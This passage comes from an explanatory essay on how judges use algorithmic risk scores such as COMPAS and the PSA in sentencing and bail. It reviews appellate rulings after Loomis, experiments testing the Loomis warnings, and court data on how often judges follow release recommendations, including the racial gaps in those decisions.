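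An Iowa case has a similar ambiguity. Montez Guise violated a no-contact order by kicking down his ex-girlfriend's door, and he pleaded guilty to burglary. Under the plea agreement, the prosecutor recommended a suspended sentence and probation. The 19-page presentence report had one sentence about a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which indicated that Guise "should be supervised at an intensive level".

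Judge Colleen Weiland discussed Guise's record, his earlier probation and parole revocations, and a new charge he had picked up while awaiting sentence. Weiland then mentioned his risk level and the need for intensive supervision, and said, "So for that reason, I'm not accepting the plea agreement." Guise got up to ten years in prison. "That reason" could mean the risk level or everything Weiland had just listed. The need for intensive supervision is also an odd reason to reject probation, though the officer who wrote the report had recommended prison too.

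### Who loses when nobody can tell

The Iowa Court of Appeals voted five to four to order a new sentencing hearing for Guise, without the Iowa Risk Revised tool. The majority said the record contained no explanation of what the tool measured or how anyone scored it. The dissenting judges objected that the majority was throwing out a sentence over one line in the report that Guise had never challenged.

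The same court also ordered resentencing for Sean Gordon, a 24-year-old who had pleaded guilty to sexually abusing a 14-year-old. A psychologist had scored him as average risk on one sex-offender tool, the STATIC-99R, and high risk on another, the SOTIPS. The psychologist cautioned that the STATIC-99R estimates "do not directly correspond to the recidivism risk of an individual offender", which is similar to the second *Loomis* warning. The judge read out both results, spent longer on the high one, and said that "all of these things" pointed to a prison term of up to ten years. The presentence report had recommended probation with a stay in a residential facility.

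In Gordon's case, the Iowa Court of Appeals said it could not "divine which factor tipped the scales toward incarceration". Under Iowa law, a defendant gets a new sentencing hearing if the judge considered any improper factor, even a secondary one. The court thought the scores were improper because no statute authorised judges to use them this way.

The Indiana and Iowa courts could not tell how the scores had affected the sentences, but they reached opposite results. The Indiana court upheld the sentence because the proper reasons were enough to support it. The Iowa court decided that the scores were improper, so it resolved the uncertainty in the defendant's favor and set the sentence aside. Wisconsin's approach is closer to Indiana's, since Loomis had to prove that the judge had relied on gender. None of these rulings depended on a finding about how much a score had changed a sentence.

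Neither Iowa defendant got a new hearing, because the Iowa Supreme Court reinstated both sentences on 14 December 2018. It ruled against Guise because he hadn't raised his due process argument at sentencing and had told the judge that the court could rely on the report (*State of Iowa v. Montez Javon Lamont Guise*, 2018). Gordon had also failed to preserve his claim for appeal (Justia, *Iowa Supreme Court Decisions 2018*, 2018). The court rejected a third appeal, *State v. Buesing*, on the same ground. These rulings did not decide whether using the scores was proper, and Guise and Buesing could still bring separate cases arguing that their lawyers had been ineffective.

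Justice Brent Appel agreed with the result in *Guise* but thought the due process argument was "certainly not frivolous". He suggested that Guise's lawyer may have kept quiet about the tool because the plea agreement was favourable and the report mentioned the tool only in passing, so "the less said the better". An objection draws the judge's attention to a bad score, but a lawyer who doesn't object can forfeit the appeal.

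By 2025, Iowa's intermediate appeals court accepted that judges may consider risk assessments. Ryan Allen argued that his assessment counted him as unemployed before prison, although he now had a prison job. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) found that the judge had used discretion properly and upheld the sentence. A month earlier, in *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), the defendant had argued that the judge didn't realise judges were allowed to consider the risk information. The court upheld the convictions but vacated the sentences and ordered a new hearing.

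### A score with legal force

Appeal courts can review the use of a score more easily when a statute specifies its effect. John Walls pleaded no contest in Kansas to making a criminal threat, and his presumptive sentence was probation. State law allowed the judge to assign him to community corrections, a stricter form of supervision, only if the LSI-R rated him a moderate risk or higher, and it rated him high.

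Walls's lawyer argued that this couldn't be right, because Walls had no drug or alcohol problem and only nonviolent misdemeanours on his record. The lawyer asked for the whole assessment but got only the cover page, with scores for broad topics. Judge David Ricke ruled that the defence had no right to the rest and assigned Walls to community corrections.

In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and held that Walls had to see the questions, his answers and the points for each before resentencing, but not any proprietary material. The court could tell that the score mattered because Judge Ricke could not have ordered community corrections, the stricter form of supervision, without it. But he could still have chosen ordinary supervision, and the ruling doesn't establish how far the score persuaded him.

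Seeing the answers doesn't always help the defendant. In *State v. Stone*, a later appeal that the defendant lost in the Kansas Court of Appeals, the trial judge had noted that the defence's corrections would have raised her score.

### Wisconsin since Loomis

ProPublica reported that Wisconsin stopped including COMPAS scores in presentence reports while *Loomis* was pending. The ruling then allowed reports to include the scores again, with the five warnings.

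In fiscal 2025, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections still used COMPAS to assess people's risk and choose programmes for them, starting when they entered its custody. These uses come after sentencing, so they don't show whether judges in 2026 still receive the scores or the warnings.

One of the warnings, that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, may already have been out of date when the court issued it. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a notice from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, took effect in January 2016, about six months before the ruling. Norming a tool to a state means ranking people against others in that state. It doesn't test whether people who score 7 reoffend more often than people who score 6, so it can't replace the validation study that the court found missing.

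### How much a judge's reasons can prove

In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated the "other independent factors" the judge had cited as showing that the score was not determinative. But the same factors can often support many different sentences, because the law allows a wide range. Malenchik's offence carried six months to three years, and his habitual-offender status added another one and a half to four and a half years. Judge Meade could therefore have chosen any total from two to seven and a half years. A long record and a pattern of dishonesty would probably have been adequate reasons for either five or seven years, so we can infer very little from them about whether the scores affected the six-year sentence.

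Asking the judge doesn't settle whether the score changed the sentence either, as the "same sentence" statement in *Loomis* showed. The closest a court can get to comparing sentences with and without the score is to order resentencing without it, as the Iowa Court of Appeals wanted for Guise. But the original judge may remember the score, and a new judge may be harsher or more lenient for unrelated reasons.

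A score can also influence a judge who never mentions it, which leaves the defendant little to appeal. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the *Loomis* opinion as one of the most sophisticated rulings on these tools. He still expected that, other things being equal, a high score would make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

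The appeals are also an unrepresentative sample. A defendant whose low score helped to win probation has no reason to challenge it, so the cases that reach higher courts mostly involve high scores and long sentences. Researchers can't use them to estimate how often scores change sentences or whether they make sentences harsher on average.

A defender of the appeal courts can reply that they review every part of sentencing this way. Guise also argued that Weiland had punished him for an assault that prosecutors never proved, because Weiland had mentioned "the underlying assault" while listing fees. The Iowa Supreme Court answered that a defendant must show that the judge relied on an uncharged offence, not just that the judge knew of it. Nobody can also check whether a sentence would have been different without the victim's statement or the judge's impression that the defendant wasn't sorry,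 so it would be strange to demand better proof for a risk score.

This is a good defence of the courts, whose job is to decide whether a judge's reasons were lawful, but it doesn't make those reasons a good measure of a score's influence. That influence is easier to measure than the influence of remorse, because researchers can give the same case file to many judges and include the score in only half of the copies.

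## Experiments with hypothetical cases and with the Loomis warnings

In a vignette experiment, people decide what to do about defendants they know only from short written descriptions. Researchers can vary who sees the risk score. They can also show everyone the score and add a warning for only some people, which separates the effect of the warning from the effect of the score. Researchers can't easily separate these effects using Wisconsin's court records, because any judge who gets a COMPAS score in a presentence report is supposed to get the warnings too.

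### Testing the warnings

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača 2021) tested the *Loomis* warnings in an experiment with 878 Americans who had jury experience, using fifty past cases. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years, so they could also check whether the warnings made participants' predictions more accurate.

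The *Loomis* court had expected warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. In this experiment, the warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

The researchers put the warnings into plain language in case the court's legal language was too hard to follow, but the results were essentially the same. They stayed the same when participants also learned that machine predictions aren't very accurate. The researchers also left out the step in which participants first decided each case without the prediction, because people may stick to an answer they have already given. The warnings still had no effect on bail. They also had no effect when the researchers used more cases of violent crime, whether the prediction was about violent reoffending or reoffending in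 general.

Then the researchers told participants how their cases had turned out and paid them for correct answers. This had a small effect on how often participants followed the advice, but it was only weakly significant, so it could fairly easily have been chance. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less often, and the effect was statistically significant. Unfortunately, participants were less likely to follow a prediction when it was closer to the truth.

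Even rejecting advice at random would usually make people less accurate. Suppose a program is right about 68 of every 100 defendants, and someone who would otherwise always follow it rejects its advice on ten of them at random. On average, the program was right about 6.8 of those ten and wrong about 3.2, so the person's accuracy drops from 68% to 64.4%. Participants who saw the graphical warnings did worse than they would have by rejecting predictions at random, because their rejections weren't random. To improve decisions, a warning would have to help people identify *which* predictions are wrong, and none of the five *Loomis* warnings does.

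*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the effect of a biased AI on people's decisions. Warnings may work less well in bail decisions, because nothing in a defendant's file shows whether the prediction will come true.

### How much influence there was to remove

The predictions may also have had little effect on people's decisions in the first place, in which case warning people to distrust them couldn't change those decisions much.

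Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, measured how seeing a computer program's prediction affected people's own predictions. They showed 103 people the sex, age, charge and criminal record of fifty defendants from Broward County, Florida, using data ProPublica had collected. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, saw the program's prediction, and could then change their answer. The program was a regression the researchers had built from the same data. It was right for 68% of defendants, close to the accuracy of COMPAS.

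Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. They moved towards the program's prediction 340 times and away from it 50 times, which raised the agreement rate from 71.7% to 77.3%. The difference, 5.6 percentage points, is the program's net influence as defined earlier.

If the predictions in the 2021 experiment had a similarly small effect, a warning that halved it would have changed about three decisions in a hundred, which is hard to detect. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence that the warnings change few decisions when the score has little influence on people, but weaker evidence about a judge who relies on it heavily.

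With every prediction, the researchers reminded the 2019 participants that the program was right only 68% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues thought this warning might partly explain the small effect, and wrote that Wisconsin requires judges to receive such information. But the five Loomis warnings contain no accuracy rate, so the participants received a more useful caution than Wisconsin judges do.

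The researchers also concluded that the program had more effect when it predicted that a defendant would *not* reoffend. There were 260 changes in that direction and 130 towards predicting a new crime. But participants initially predicted a new crime in 48% of their answers, while the program did so for only about a third of the defendants. Most disagreements were therefore about people who the program predicted would not reoffend, so participants had more chances to switch in that direction.

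The number of participants' answers that disagreed with the program fell from 1,149 to 939 (18%) where it predicted no new crime, and from 309 to 229 (26%) where it predicted one. Participants who disagreed with the program were thus, if anything, more willing to accept a prediction of a new crime than a prediction of none. A tool like this might make lenient judges harsher, even though it made these rather pessimistic participants more lenient.

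Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make people use the program more, with about 20 participants in each version. Telling participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended made no difference, and neither did paying them 20 pence for each correct answer and deducting 20 pence for each wrong one. Paying them to agree with the program, whether or not it was right, raised the share of answers they changed by six to eight percentage points, roughly doubling it. The nearest equivalent in a court is probably a rule that makes it harder to depart from a recommendation, for instance by requiring written reasons. If judges respond in the same way, such a rule would affect their decisions more than anything they learn about the tool's accuracy.

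### Changed estimates and unchanged decisions

In another experiment, the score had a much larger effect. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk assessment's estimate. The researchers had built the assessment from the records of 47,141 felony defendants, and its AUC was 0.67, similar to those of the tools courts use.

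For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

where *c* is the average estimate of participants who didn't see the score, *t* is the average estimate of those who did, and *r* is the score itself. If people without the score say 40%, the score says 60% and people with the score say 52%, then the influence is 12/20 = 0.6. This is the same quantity as the weight *w* in the earlier example about discounting a COMPAS score. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

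Participants gave the score an average weight of 0.61, more than they gave their own judgement. They were right to, since the score was more accurate than they were, and seeing it improved their estimates. But only 24% of those who saw it did better than the score alone.

The score had more influence in Green and Chen's experiment than in the other, where a similar program changed only 7.6% of answers. Part of the reason may be that Green and Chen didn't ask participants to commit to an answer before seeing the score. The type of answer also matters, because someone who lowers an estimate from 70% to 60% has changed it a good deal but would still answer "yes" if asked whether the defendant will reoffend.

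The *Loomis* warnings may have changed estimates but not bail decisions for the same reason. As in the earlier example of two judges discounting a score, a lower estimate changes the decision only if it crosses the threshold for release. Alternatively, participants may have based their decisions partly on something other than risk, such as the seriousness of the charge. If the first explanation is right, a warning could still change the decision in a borderline case, which is where a score matters most.

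*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment by the same researchers on how people turn risk estimates into decisions. Of the 2,140 laypeople who took part, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial and the rest considered applicants for home improvement loans. Green and Chen suspected that showing people a risk score would also make them care more about risk. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves a judge's estimate of the risk without changing anything else, including how much the judge cares about risk compared with the defendant's liberty.

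To find out, Green and Chen needed to know how risky participants thought each defendant was. Asking the people who made the decisions would have drawn their attention to risk and spoiled the comparison. So some participants only estimated risk and others only decided whether to release or detain, and in each group some saw the score and some didn't. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in for how risky the people making the decisions thought that defendant was.

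Their results for defendants awaiting trial fit two curves, where *x* is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points:

- without the score, log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60*x*
- with the score, log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87*x*

(Log-odds are another way to write a probability, with zero meaning 50%.) The second curve, for people who saw the score, is steeper. Showing the score lowered the chance of detention from about 28% to 22% at a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it from about 70% to 79% at a perceived risk of 60%. The curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42%. Seeing a score therefore made people's decisions depend more on how risky they thought the defendant was.

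The method could account for part of the steeper slope. People who see the same score probably agree more closely about a defendant's risk, so the average estimate is closer to each person's own estimate. That alone would make decisions appear to follow risk more closely. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates.

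When participants considered loan applications, seeing the score cut their average estimate of an applicant's risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more loans. But the rejection rate hardly moved (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it), because participants who saw the score were also less willing to accept any given level of risk. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at the decisions would have thought the score had no effect.

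Participants didn't seem to notice that they had changed how they weighed risk. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't. In the 2019 experiment, people could tell roughly how much the score had affected their estimates. But a judge who sincerely says a score made no difference could be mistaken about how it affected the final step of turning an estimate into a sentence.

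### Race and income

In both of Green and Chen's experiments, scores affected Black and white defendants differently. In the 2019 experiment, when the score was lower than participants would otherwise have guessed, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. These higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. By this measure, the gap was small and could have been due to chance.

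Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of estimates) than for white defendants (22%). Race itself did not explain these departures once Green and Chen controlled for defendants' other characteristics. Participants went higher for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and the Black defendants in the data had more of these on average. The score already included those facts, so participants were counting them twice, as Horne may have done in *Loomis*.

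In the 2021 experiment, the score reduced detention for both groups, from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants and from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants. In Green and Chen's simulations, the gap between Black and white detention rates was 5.6 percentage points when the score changed only participants' estimates of risk, and 7.5 points when it also changed how they weighed risk. The second gap was larger because the score made participants more likely to detain defendants they thought were high-risk, and they thought Black defendants were riskier on average.

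In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) randomly gave 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of the same case. The versions differed in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and in whether the file included risk assessment information. The judges chose between probation, jail and prison.

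The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one, even though it was identical in both files. This held after the researchers controlled for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. They suggest that a judge thinking about blame may see poverty as a reason for leniency, while a judge thinking about the future may see it as a sign that the person will offend again. The risk information may have shifted judges' attention from blame to future offending.

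This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that risk information can change what judges decide, though opposite effects like these could cancel out in a court's overall incarceration rate. But every judge read a version of the same case, so the result might differ for another crime or kind of risk report. The experiment also varied only the risk information and the defendant's income, so it can't show whether the *Loomis* warnings would have reduced the effect.

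### From laypeople to judges

The test of the *Loomis* warnings used people with jury experience, not judges. Jurors don't set bail or regularly read presentence reports.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defended using laypeople in their 2019 experiment partly by arguing that judges differ in their experience with these tools and in local attitudes to jail, which would make the comparison less clear. This argument isn't very convincing, because random assignment would spread those differences evenly between the groups, as it did for the 340 judges. Green and Chen argue more convincingly that experiments on laypeople can reveal problems before a court adopts a tool, while studies of real courts come only after the tool has affected many defendants. They also accept that judges' specialised knowledge and professional identity shape how they respond to a score.

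Other research gives some reason to think judges would behave like the laypeople here. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, Engel (2022) surveyed experiments on judging and found that judges are prone to anchoring, have trouble with probabilities and find it hard to ignore evidence they have ruled inadmissible. In one experiment, judges didn't respond to differences in the validity and reliability of expert testimony. In another, spelling out the limits of an expert's evidence, much as the *Loomis* warnings try to do for risk scores, had no measurable effect. But legal training does seem to help with some things. In another experiment Engel cites, professional judges, unlike laypeople, kept their attitudes on controversial policies out of their decisions. Judges who are used to setting aside their personal views might also be better at setting aside a score.

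Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, gave three randomised vignettes to 146 criminal justice professionals. Participants were less likely to choose release on recognizance (ROR) when the defendant had no lawyer at the first hearing, or when the court kept a traditional system of cash bail. Structured guidelines made no difference to their use of ROR or bail. This suggests that a court's existing habits can limit how much a score affects decisions. But only 8.3% of the participants (about 12 people) were judges, and the largest group was defence lawyers, so the result for guidelines shows little about how a judge would respond to a recommendation.

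The experiment itself may affect how people treat a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. People may rely on a tool more when they see it in a larger share of their cases. They may respond less if it labels too many people high risk, or if they have seen it make mistakes. These are models of how judges might behave, and there is some evidence against the last two. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues began with mostly wrong advice, or with mostly predictions of a new crime, participants' willingness to follow the program didn't change significantly. But with 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. A half-hour online study is also too short for participants to develop the trust or irritation that a judge might feel after a year with the same tool.

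Hypothetical cases also contain much less information than real ones. Participants in these online experiments typically had five to seven facts about a defendant, and no lawyer argued with them about what the facts meant. They may therefore have given the score more weight than a judge would after hearing from both sides. On the other hand, they could take as long as they liked over each defendant, while a commissioner with 40 people to see in an afternoon might rely on the score to decide quickly. So it isn't clear whether these experiments overstate or understate the influence of a score in court.

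These experiments also can't reproduce what a judge has at stake. A judge who releases someone with a high score may be blamed if that person then hurts somebody, and some judges have to win re-election. A judge who follows the score can cite it later to defend the decision. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to imitate this pressure with money, but participants lost at most 50 pence for wrongly predicting that a defendant would not reoffend.

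## How often judges follow release recommendations

Unlike the experiments, court records show what judges did with real defendants. Researchers usually use these records to calculate agreement rates. They often say that a judge "followed" a recommendation when they mean only that the decision matched it.

### New York City

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 release decisions that New York City judges made between 2021 and 2023 at arraignment, a defendant's first court appearance. Before arraignment, staff from CJA, the city's pretrial agency, interview the defendant and calculate a score from 0 to 25. Higher scores are better, unlike on the PSA. In a recent check of the assessment's accuracy, 96% of released people with a score of 25 attended every court date, compared with fewer than half of those with a score of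 11 or less. The judge and both lawyers receive one of three recommendations: ROR, "consider all options", or not ROR.

The score predicts only court attendance, which fits New York law. Judges there may set bail to make sure someone returns to court, but not because they think the person is dangerous. The law isn't entirely consistent, though, because since 2022 it has also required judges in every case to consider any history of using or possessing a gun and whether the alleged crime involved serious harm.

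Goh and colleagues counted a judge as following an ROR recommendation only if the judge granted ROR. Supervised release, bail and remand (jail without the option of bail) all counted as departures. When the assessment recommended against ROR, any of those stricter outcomes counted as following it. The researchers couldn't score the middle recommendation, which was to consider all options, because every decision is consistent with it.

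The count also leaves out people whom the police released with a ticket to appear in court, since CJA doesn't interview them. Only people charged with misdemeanours or the lowest class of felony can get these tickets, so the count probably misses many of the easiest release decisions.

The assessment recommended release on recognizance (ROR) for 88% of defendants, and judges granted it to 63%. They followed 83% of ROR recommendations in misdemeanour cases, 51% in nonviolent felony cases and 30% in violent felony cases. Of the violent felony cases with an ROR recommendation, judges set bail or remand in 41% and ordered supervised release in 29%. If supervised release counted as following the recommendation, the rate for violent felonies would be 59%.

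The differences between charges mostly reflect how often judges grant release on recognizance (ROR). In violent felony cases, the assessment recommended ROR for 79% of people and judges granted it to 25%. Even if everyone granted ROR had been recommended for it, judges would have followed only 32% (25/79) of the recommendations. The actual rate of 30% is close to that maximum, as are the rates for nonviolent felonies (51%, with a maximum of 55%) and misdemeanours (83%, with a maximum of 85%).

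When New York judges granted release on recognizance (ROR), the assessment had nearly always recommended it. But they granted ROR less often than the assessment recommended, especially for felonies.

### Differences between boroughs

The boroughs differed most in nonviolent felony cases. Judges followed 72% of ROR recommendations in the Bronx and 58% in Brooklyn, but 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In violent felony cases, they followed between 27% and 33% in every borough.

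Differences between defendants explain some of this. People charged in Manhattan, for example, had more convictions and warrants and were more likely to have no current address. After controlling for such differences, Goh and colleagues found that judges were 11 percentage points more likely to follow an ROR recommendation in the Bronx than in Staten Island, and 9 points more likely in Brooklyn. Manhattan and Queens were in between.

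Bronx judges' high rate of agreement with recommendations for ROR probably reflects leniency more than trust in the assessment. Outside violent felony cases, they granted ROR more often than judges in other boroughs, whatever the assessment recommended. They were the least likely to follow a recommendation against ROR. They followed it in only half of misdemeanour cases and in 67% of nonviolent felony cases, compared with at least 91% in every other borough.

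Agreement can also change a lot while the tool stays the same. The city introduced the current assessment in late 2019. In violent felony cases, judges followed 44% of ROR recommendations in early 2020, before the pandemic, and 33% by the end of that year. Between 2021 and 2023, the rate fell from 38% to 27% in Queens but rose from 26% to 35% in Staten Island. Prosecutors may explain part of this variation, since each borough has its own district attorney and older research suggests that prosecutors' bail requests strongly influence New York judges. Goh and colleagues didn't try to measure that effect.

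RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges follow release recommendations less than 40% of the time and 22% follow them more than 70% of the time.

### A county where judges were more lenient than the advice

When judges in New York felony cases departed from the assessment, they were usually stricter. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) found that departures in a large county in the southeastern United States were usually more lenient. The study covered 8,486 people assessed with the PSA in 2017 and 2018. Pretrial services officers recommended detention for 78% of them, but judges detained only 39%.

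Judges followed the recommendation in 53% of decisions. They followed 81% of release recommendations but 45% of detention recommendations. They released 3,635 people against recommendations to detain them and detained 352 against recommendations to release them.

Officers made these recommendations, and the local table that converts PSA scores into release conditions has no option to recommend detention. The officers were often much stricter than the scores suggested. They recommended detention for 52% of people with a failure-to-appear score of 1, the lowest risk. Judges detained only 14% of that group, compared with 71% of people with a score of 6. So the judges' decisions tracked the scores fairly closely, even though the judges rejected much of the officers' advice. The judges may have used the scores, or they may have reached similar conclusions from the same criminal records.

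Bechtel and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Copp and colleagues (2022) of another southeastern district, which used the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. Judges there agreed with the tool in fewer than half of cases, and their overrides tended to be stricter than its recommendations.

Judges were also stricter than the same tool in Prince William County, Virginia. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) covers 1,990 cases there from 2016 to 2019. By the paper's reconstruction, the tool recommended detention for 13% of defendants, while judges detained 52%. Judges therefore detained at least 39% of all defendants against a recommendation to release them, and followed at most 55% of the release recommendations.

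Santa Cruz County, California, reported that judges followed 67% of PSA recommendations in 2023, including 77% of those for release and 52% of those for detention. In Washington, DC, the share of initial release orders that matched the D.C. Pretrial Services Agency's recommendations fell from 84% in fiscal 2021 to 69% in 2023, then rose to 83% in 2025 (D.C. Pretrial Services Agency, 2026). The city's release rate stayed between 85% and 89% throughout, so changes in that rate can't explain much of the fall and rise.

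### Hearings where prosecutors ask for detention

New Jersey has largely replaced cash bail with a system of release based on risk, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Myth v. Fact* (2023), and Illinois has abolished cash bail. In both states, a judge can detain a defendant before trial only if the prosecutor requests it. Detention hearings therefore involve only defendants whom a prosecutor already considers too risky to release.

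Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 of these hearings in one New Jersey courtroom, all held by video. Judges often departed from the PSA recommendation. For most defendants, including many with lower risk scores, they ordered either detention or release under the strictest monitoring. Departures were related to signs that a defendant might be dangerous, such as the number of alleged offences and whether the person was already under monitoring.

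In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, a coalition that campaigned to abolish cash bail sent more than 50 volunteers to watch detention hearings in May and June 2025. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges ordered detention in 73.8% of the 167 hearings the volunteers saw.

About 30% of the defendants had the lowest PSA scores, which Segal and colleagues defined as 1 for failure to appear and 1 or 2 for a new arrest. Judges detained 58.7% of this group and put another 21.7% on electronic monitoring. The researchers conclude that judges don't appear to be taking the scores into account, but their figures imply that judges detained roughly 80% of everyone else, so people with the lowest scores were detained less often. The scores may have helped them, or judges may have noticed that they had no convictions or missed court dates.

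A spokesperson for the chief judge's office, quoted in WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026), replied that it was "misleading" to judge the law's application by the 73.8% figure because "there is no mandated number or quota for detentions or release". The spokesperson said that judges and prosecutors were using the discretion the law gives them.

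That reply reasonably accounts for the overall rate, since prosecutors choose which cases to bring, and even a judge who applied the law perfectly might detain most of these defendants. The volunteers' figure may also be a little high. In prosecutors' own data for the same two months, judges detained about two-thirds of the people prosecutors asked them to detain (cited in the *Chicago Reader*, quoted in Miller 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). But the reply doesn't explain why judges detained most of the people with the lowest scores. The charges may be part of the reason, since 67% of the hearings were mainly about gun possession. The volunteers reported that judges often treated the gun charge itself as evidence of danger.

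The table shows how often judges followed recommendations, using rates that count release recommendations separately from stricter ones. Cook County's rate covers only people with the lowest scores, which are counted as recommendations to release.

| Place and period | Cases | What counted as following release advice | Release advice followed | Stricter advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2021–2023: violent felonies | 251,917 across all charges | ROR | 30% | 96% |
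| New York City: nonviolent felonies | (as above) | ROR | 51% | 89% |
| New York City: misdemeanours | (as above) | ROR | 83% | 75% |
| Southeastern county, 2017–2018 | 8,486 | Release | 81% | 45% |
| Santa Cruz County, 2023 | About 2,900 assessments | Release | 77% | 52% |
| Cook County, May–June 2025 | About 50 of 167 hearings | Release, with or without electronic monitoring | 41% | – |

### Which recommendations judges override

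Judges in New York felony cases agreed with nearly all recommendations against release on recognizance (ROR) but with a much smaller share of recommendations for it. This could happen even if judges ignored the assessment. A judge who grants ROR to only 25% of violent felony defendants, without looking at the assessment, will still agree with most of its recommendations against ROR. Selective use of the assessment could also explain the pattern. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found, through interviews in four large courts, that judges invoke scores selectively to justify harsher decisions.

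Among violent felony defendants with a ROR recommendation, judges granted ROR to 48% of those charged with assault but only 11% of those charged with firearm or weapon offences. This gap is hard to justify on the basis of court attendance alone. Goh and colleagues point out that people released on violent felony charges are more likely than others to return to court, and a separate study of New York cases found the same for felony weapons charges. The assessment is also already stricter with violent felonies, requiring a higher score for a ROR recommendation.

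A likely explanation for these overrides is that judges worry about what a person charged with a gun crime might do if released, even though New York law doesn't let them set bail for that reason. Judges could argue that the law now tells them to consider a history of gun possession. In either case, they are weighing something the assessment wasn't designed to predict, so an override doesn't necessarily mean they doubt its prediction.

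Goh and colleagues found that women were 17 percentage points more likely than men to receive ROR in violent felony cases where it was recommended, controlling for the charge, criminal record and other factors. Judges in the southeastern county were also more likely to release women than men against a recommendation to detain.

### Counting warrants and housing twice

The New York score takes off points for past warrants, recent convictions, pending cases and unstable housing. People who get an ROR recommendation have scored as likely to return to court even after those deductions. A judge who refuses ROR because of an old warrant is counting that warrant a second time. Participants in Green and Chen's online experiment seemed to do this with past arrests.

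Goh and colleagues found signs of double counting. Judges were less likely to follow a recommendation for release on recognizance (ROR) if the person had two or more warrants in the past five years, a conviction in the past year or a pending case. People with no current address were about half as likely to get the recommended ROR as people who had lived at their last two addresses for at least three years.

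However, these comparisons were between people with the same recommendation, and ROR recommendations cover a wide range of scores. Someone with an old warrant will usually have a lower score than someone without one. A judge who was more cautious about a 20 than a 25 would therefore also seem to be counting warrants twice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people with the same score but different records.

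Even so, judges' caution seems out of proportion to the risk. In violent felony cases, they granted ROR to 39% of people with a perfect score of 25 and 29% of those with 23 or 24. Yet in the accuracy study, 96% of people with a 25 and 93% of those with a 23 or 24 attended every court date. Judges granted ROR to just 17% of people with scores of 19 to 22, who were also recommended for it.

### Racial gaps

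In violent felony cases, the New York assessment recommended release on recognizance (ROR) for 78% of Black defendants, 78% of Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. But judges followed the recommendation for only 26% of Black defendants, compared with 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. They set bail for 44% of Black, 39% of Hispanic and 29% of white defendants.

After Goh and colleagues controlled for borough, year, age, sex, charge, criminal record and housing, the Black–white gap in release on recognizance (ROR) fell from 17 percentage points to 9, and the gap in bail from 15 to 6. Across all charges, the gap in ROR after controls was 3 points.

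Goh and colleagues attribute the part of the gap that disappeared to judges giving too much weight to criminal history and housing. That is probably one cause, but they also controlled for the charge and the borough at the same time. If Black defendants were more often charged with firearm offences, for which judges rarely grant ROR, part of the gap would come from how judges treat those charges.

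Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining 9 points don't prove racial bias either. Their data grouped robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping into one category, so some differences in the seriousness of the charges could have remained. Still, the assessment's recommendations for Black and white defendants were nearly the same, but many more Black defendants ended up with bail.

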